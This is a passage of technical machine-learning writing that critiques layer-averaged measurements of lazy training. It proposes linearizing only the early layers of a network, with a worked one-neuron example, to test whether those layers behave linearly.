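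Several of the measurements would have been easy to report by layer. Chizat and colleagues define the share of stable ReLU units separately for each layer but report only the average. In a network with ten equally weighted layers, an average of 95 percent could mean that every layer is at 95 percent, or that nine are at 100 percent and one is at 50. The average shows what happened in individual layers only when it is at an extreme. In the wide linearized networks it was 100 percent, so every layer must have been at or very near 100 percent.

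Fort and colleagues combine the on-off patterns of all layers into one number, and they compute kernel distance over all the weights together. Graldi and colleagues compare features before and after training at every residual block, but their main results are averages. Vyas and colleagues show that features in different layers agree across widths, but this agreement doesn't show which layers changed most during training.

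A direct test would linearize only some of the layers. Write u for the early weights, v for the later weights and u₀ for the early weights at initialization. The half-linearized network is

f(x; u₀, v) + ∇ᵤf(x; u₀, v) · (u − u₀)

One way to test whether the early layers are lazy is to make the output linear in the early weights only, so that the later layers can still learn features. If this model trained in the same way as the full network and reached the same accuracy, the early layers would be lazy in the sense of near-linearity, whatever the later layers did. Linearizing the later layers instead would provide a control. Repeating the test from different epochs, as Fort and colleagues did for the whole network, would show whether the early layers become lazy only after an initial period of learning.

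Even if the half-linearized model matches the network, the gradient with respect to the early weights may have changed during training. In the one-neuron network f = a·w·x, the half-linearized model is exact because the output is linear in w for any given a. At a = 2.2 and w = 1.4, the model and the network both give 3.08. If the gradient with respect to w is also held at its initial value of 2, the model gives 2.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 3. The difference of 0.08 comes from the change in the later weight. Running both versions would distinguish an early layer whose own effect is nonlinear from one whose effect changes only because the later layers have moved. The whole-network studies cannot make this distinction, so they do not directly test whether early layers are lazy.
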